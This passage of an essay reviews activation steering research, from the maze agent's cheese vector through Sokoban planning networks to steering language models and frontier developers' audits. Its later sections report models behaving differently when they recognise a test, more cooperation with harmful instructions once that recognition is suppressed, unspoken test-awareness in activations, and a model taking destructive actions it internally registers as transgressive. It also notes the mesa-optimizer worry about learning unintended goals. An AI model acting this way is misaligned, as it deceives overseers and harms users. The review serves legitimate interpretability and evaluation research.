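Turner's reply was more general. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that normally tracks the cheese, so changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would count as changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that are not themselves motivational, so people will often look at such a part and wonder where the motivation is.

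He is right about that, but an agent's goal can still be distinct from what it sees even if both reduce to ordinary parts. A thermostat's thermometer and dial are both ordinary parts, and warming the thermometer by five degrees affects the heating just as turning the dial down by five does. They differ in what else depends on them. If a display shows the thermometer's reading, warming the thermometer makes the display wrong, while turning the dial does not. The maze network has only one known use for the cheese's location, influencing where the mouse goes, so the mouse's behaviour offers no similar second check on whether an edit changed its goal or what it sees.

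Turner's own analogy has the same ambiguity. He imagined recording a person's brain activity at home with and without the smell of a donut, then adding the difference to their brain activity at work, so that they want to eat more donuts. Presumably, the most direct effect would be that they smell a donut at work and want one for that reason. Turner acknowledged that the analogy might break down at this step and that he could change his mind about whether the top-right vector makes the network "want" the corner.

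The evidence fits better with the cheese edits changing what the mouse sees than with them changing its goal. A stronger or weaker desire for cheese should affect the mouse wherever the cheese is, but the cheese vector stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares from its original position. Retargeting moves the place that attracts the mouse, but the mouse still tends to ignore cheese far from the corner. None of these edits changed how much the mouse favours cheese over the corner in general. The evidence is less clear for the top-right vector, and the 11% from the resampling test is still unexplained.

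### Whether editing beliefs gives control

The commenter accepted that changing the mouse's belief can redirect it, but worried that this would not give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. A capable robot made to believe that its parcel is in the kitchen might go there, send someone else, or decide that its camera is broken. The commenter suspected that other parts of an agent might allow reliable control, and would call those parts the agent's values.

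Turner largely agreed. He didn't think redirecting a highly capable AI's goals from inside was a very practical way to control it, and said such control wasn't his main reason for the work. He wanted to understand how training builds motivations, so that developers could design training to produce the goals they intend. It still matters for that purpose whether the team had found a motivation or an input to one.

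Later work shows that researchers can also edit an agent's plan, which is closer to its actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes could predict the agent's plan, meaning whether it would later step onto each square and from which direction, and which way it would push a box off that square.

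The researchers could edit these activations to steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen. Editing a plan leaves the rest of the network less to compute than editing a belief does. But it doesn't change the goal either, since the agent may still be trying to get the boxes onto their targets.

Some recent evidence also supports the commenter's doubt. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b move through a 9 by 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations correctly identified in every held-out case whether it had the key, and identified its position to within one square in 95.5% of cases. But in three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction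 anyway.

When the researchers transplanted written reasoning from one decision to another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. Their activation edits gave only limited control, even when they targeted representations that probes could read very well. The researchers may have edited the wrong activations, or edited them too weakly. But this task is hardly more complicated than the mouse's, so editing an agent's belief can be a poor way to change its behavior even when no elaborate plan interferes.

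## Do the results carry over to other agents and to language models?

Both the method and the findings of the maze study could carry over to other systems. The method is to compare the activations from two inputs, add or subtract the difference, and watch what the agent does. The main findings about this network are that some of its channels track the cheese and that more than one thing influences where the mouse goes. The method could work widely even if no other network has a similar internal structure.

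### The other maze networks

The most similar agents are the 14 other networks that Langosco's team trained, which differ only in where the cheese could be during training. Turner had avoided looking at results from them so that he could test his predictions. He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would clearly work in at least seven of them. Roughly, he would count it as working if subtracting it left far fewer arrows pointing to the cheese in mazes where the agent normally goes there.

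This turned out to be too pessimistic. The vector worked in twelve of the fourteen networks, though less cleanly for n = 14. The n = 1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so the vector had nothing to remove, and the n = 2 network does so too rarely to tell whether the vector worked.

The team originally tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and picked one that looked interesting, so the result could have been a fluke. Turner reused that layer for the other networks, which makes the repetition a better test in this respect. But he judged the results by eye, and all 15 networks share a design, a game and a training algorithm. He also reported only on the vector, so it is unclear whether the other networks also have cheese-tracking channels.

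### An agent with four things to collect

A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended the maze study to Heist, a related game, in a thesis summarised online in 2026. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

The student put each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a T-shaped maze and compared the activations. If this network worked like the maze network, some channels should track the blue key and others the gem. The first layer had such specialised channels, but in later layers the same channels responded to all four objects at different levels. In one of these layers, a channel's average activation over an episode followed nearly the same curve for every object (average correlation 0.956), shifted up or down.

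The student therefore tried a very crude edit, adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer. In a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time without the edit and the green key first 94% of the time with it. Difference vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well.

The student suggests that strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, and that they rise towards zero as it collects things. Adding a constant would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time, and the student concedes that it is hard to predict which number leads to which object. In a cleaner test, with the activations set to zero in three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

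The thesis covers one game and one small architecture, and most of its results come from a single saved version of the network. The added constants also push activations outside their normal range. The maze network is much deeper than the thesis's network, so the differences between their results may come from their designs rather than the number of targets. Still, the thesis raises a doubt about the original finding, because the maze game contains only one object, and a channel for cheese would look identical to a channel for "whatever to fetch next".

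The agent is more like the mouse in its behaviour than in its channels. In the four-armed maze, it could have walked straight to the gem, but it usually started collecting the keys in the order it had learned. Both this and the mouse's pull towards the corner look like habits from training that no longer serve a purpose.

### An agent that plans

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed is the best evidence on whether small agents can contain search. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has only 1.28 million parameters, but it runs its three layers three times before every move and carries activations over to the next move as memory.

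In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe signs of planning in an agent's behaviour. The agent often moves in circles before touching a box. It also solves more levels when it is shown the opening position several times before its first move, so it seems to use the extra time to plan.

They found that 59 of the network's 96 memory channels hold the plan. Each of these "path channels" stands for one direction or a combination of directions. High activation on a square in a "right" channel means that a box (or the agent) will later move right from that square. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the gap isn't only due to there being more path channels.

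The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

1. It activates squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase a dead end.
4. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route wins.

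The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the weights. When they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They also found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

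Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Researchers have worried since 2019 that such a system might learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Whether this network qualifies depends on how strictly one defines "search". It develops several routes and discards the worse ones. But it doesn't appear to score routes by length, although training deducted 0.1 points per step, and it tends to take whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one. I would call this search in a modest sense, and it is enough to make small agents useful for studying search.

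The study also suggests that it is easier to read a signal in a network than to find the signal that controls its behaviour. Edits to the agent-movement channels produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on earlier linear probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. AI agents doing research seem to have the same difficulty. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and withheld what Bush's team had found in it. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, but they were better at reading plans than at changing them, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

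### From cheese to "niceness"

In 2023 Turner conjectured that the method would also extend to language models, where one could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. For example, one might record a model's activations on prompts that lead it to be nice and on prompts that don't, then add the difference to later forward passes. If such vectors combined cleanly and each had five settings, from strongly subtracted to strongly added, ten of them would give 5^10, or nearly ten million, versions of a model. His confidence that something like this would work stood at 65% after fluctuating in early March. Two readers gave probabilities of 85% and 90% that at least one such vector would work, and 55% and 75% that the technique would work better in larger models.

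The team soon tried the method on GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by five and added it to a forward pass on "I hate you because". The model then continued with compliments instead of insults. Most of their vectors took minutes to find, but an hour's search produced none that made the model write in French. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and his co-authors reported record results at turning negative text positive and making text less toxic, on models including LLaMA-3 and OPT.

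A weak version of the conjecture was right, since adding simple differences between activations can change the topic and tone of a language model's output. This is far from changing the model's values. The team replaced the name "algebraic value editing" with "activation addition", which doesn't imply that the method edits values.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) also applied the method to robots, though to control how a robot moves rather than what it is trying to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The team looked for neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and held them at a fixed value, much as Turner's team did with one activation in channel 55. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons made a robot's hand move about 28% further on average than fixing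 the "slow" ones.

### How well steering works in language models

Later tests have been less encouraging. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, tried three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, asked why vectors work for some concepts and not others. They compared activations on desired and undesired answers, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

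SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of desired + total variance of undesired)

The steering vector μ is the average difference between the two groups, and the ratio is its squared length divided by the sum of the groups' total variances. If μ has length 3 and each group has a total variance of 9, the ratio is 9/18 = 0.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. In artificial data where the true direction of a concept was known, the ratio was high when μ pointed close to that direction.

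This may help explain why the maze was such a good place to discover the method. Turner's team could make two pictures that were identical except for the cheese. Two texts that differ only in niceness are much harder to write, so the difference between them picks up other things as well. (The link between the ratio and steering is only a correlation, and the researchers tested multiple-choice answers, not free writing.)

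Even when steering works, there is often an easier way to get the same result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model graded how clearly each answer expressed a target concept, whether it still addressed the question and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

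| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Learned steering (A-PSR) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

DiffMean, the method most similar to the cheese vector, performs worst here. A-PSR, which learns its direction and adjusts its strength from word to word, expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does but strays further from the question. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven side effects, including changes in mathematics and safety, and found that no activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without doing more damage overall. Both models are small by current standards, so these results don't settle how steering compares with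 prompting in the largest ones.

Turner ran into the same problem at Google DeepMind, in a project with Kurzeja. Simple difference vectors had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested they didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5, so the team trained its vectors instead. At first these raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. After Google upgraded the model, it scored 92.6% with the vectors, but 95% with 256 example questions in the prompt, and fine-tuning did at least as well. The team ended the project and called the result "largely negative".

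Simple vectors may also work less well on larger models. The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes trying to make Gemma 3 models answer that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. This worked on small models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test was quick and used the simplest kind of vector. Its author suspects that false facts are unusually hard to induce, and a commenter using a different technique saw no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, but it suggests the opposite of what the two readers expected in 2023.

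### What developers use steering for

Frontier developers use steering, mostly to test models before release. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Testing is a sensible use for steering because an auditor can learn something from a vector that is too unreliable to build into a product.

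Anthropic has also planned to steer models in ordinary use. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company announced Fable 5 would quietly limit its help with developing frontier AI, using steering vectors among other methods. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours, after people reacted angrily to the secrecy.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, an audit found that steering the model with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it with negative emotions made them rarer. The vectors clearly affected behaviour, but few people would have guessed the direction of the effect from their labels, which should worry anyone hoping to find a vector that makes a model nicer.

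Some newer tools could not have come from a maze agent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, which requires a network that can already write. Anthropic used this technique in its audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented a belief that it was in a test, but its output did not mention this.

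Reading such a belief does not show how it affects the model's behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

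### Whether language-model agents act on what they represent

In the maze network, editing the cheese's apparent location often redirected the mouse. In language models, a representation can have much less influence on the model's actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a 5 by 5 grid. The models saw only the neighbouring squares and had to remember the rest. The researchers trained a linear probe to read from the activations how good each of the four moves was, judged by the remaining distance to the goal on the map seen so far.

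In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also worked for detours around known obstacles, where simply heading towards the goal fails. The models therefore seem to have the information they need and often fail to use it, much as Okcu's team found with walls. Models may also recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user while its internals indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive.

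Luo and colleagues then found that pushing activations in the direction that the probe reads had weak and inconsistent effects. They got better results by comparing the model's activations when a square was blocked with those when it was free, and learning from many such pairs how activations change as a move gets better or worse. For one model, a controller built on the same idea raised the average score on a simulated shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452.

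Turner's team also made the cheese vector by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect, so this part of the method does seem to carry over, at least where researchers can construct such pairs. But in both of these tasks the goal came from the prompt, and the edits changed how well the model pursued it. The results therefore don't show where a language model would store a goal it had learned in training, or whether anyone could change that goal this way.
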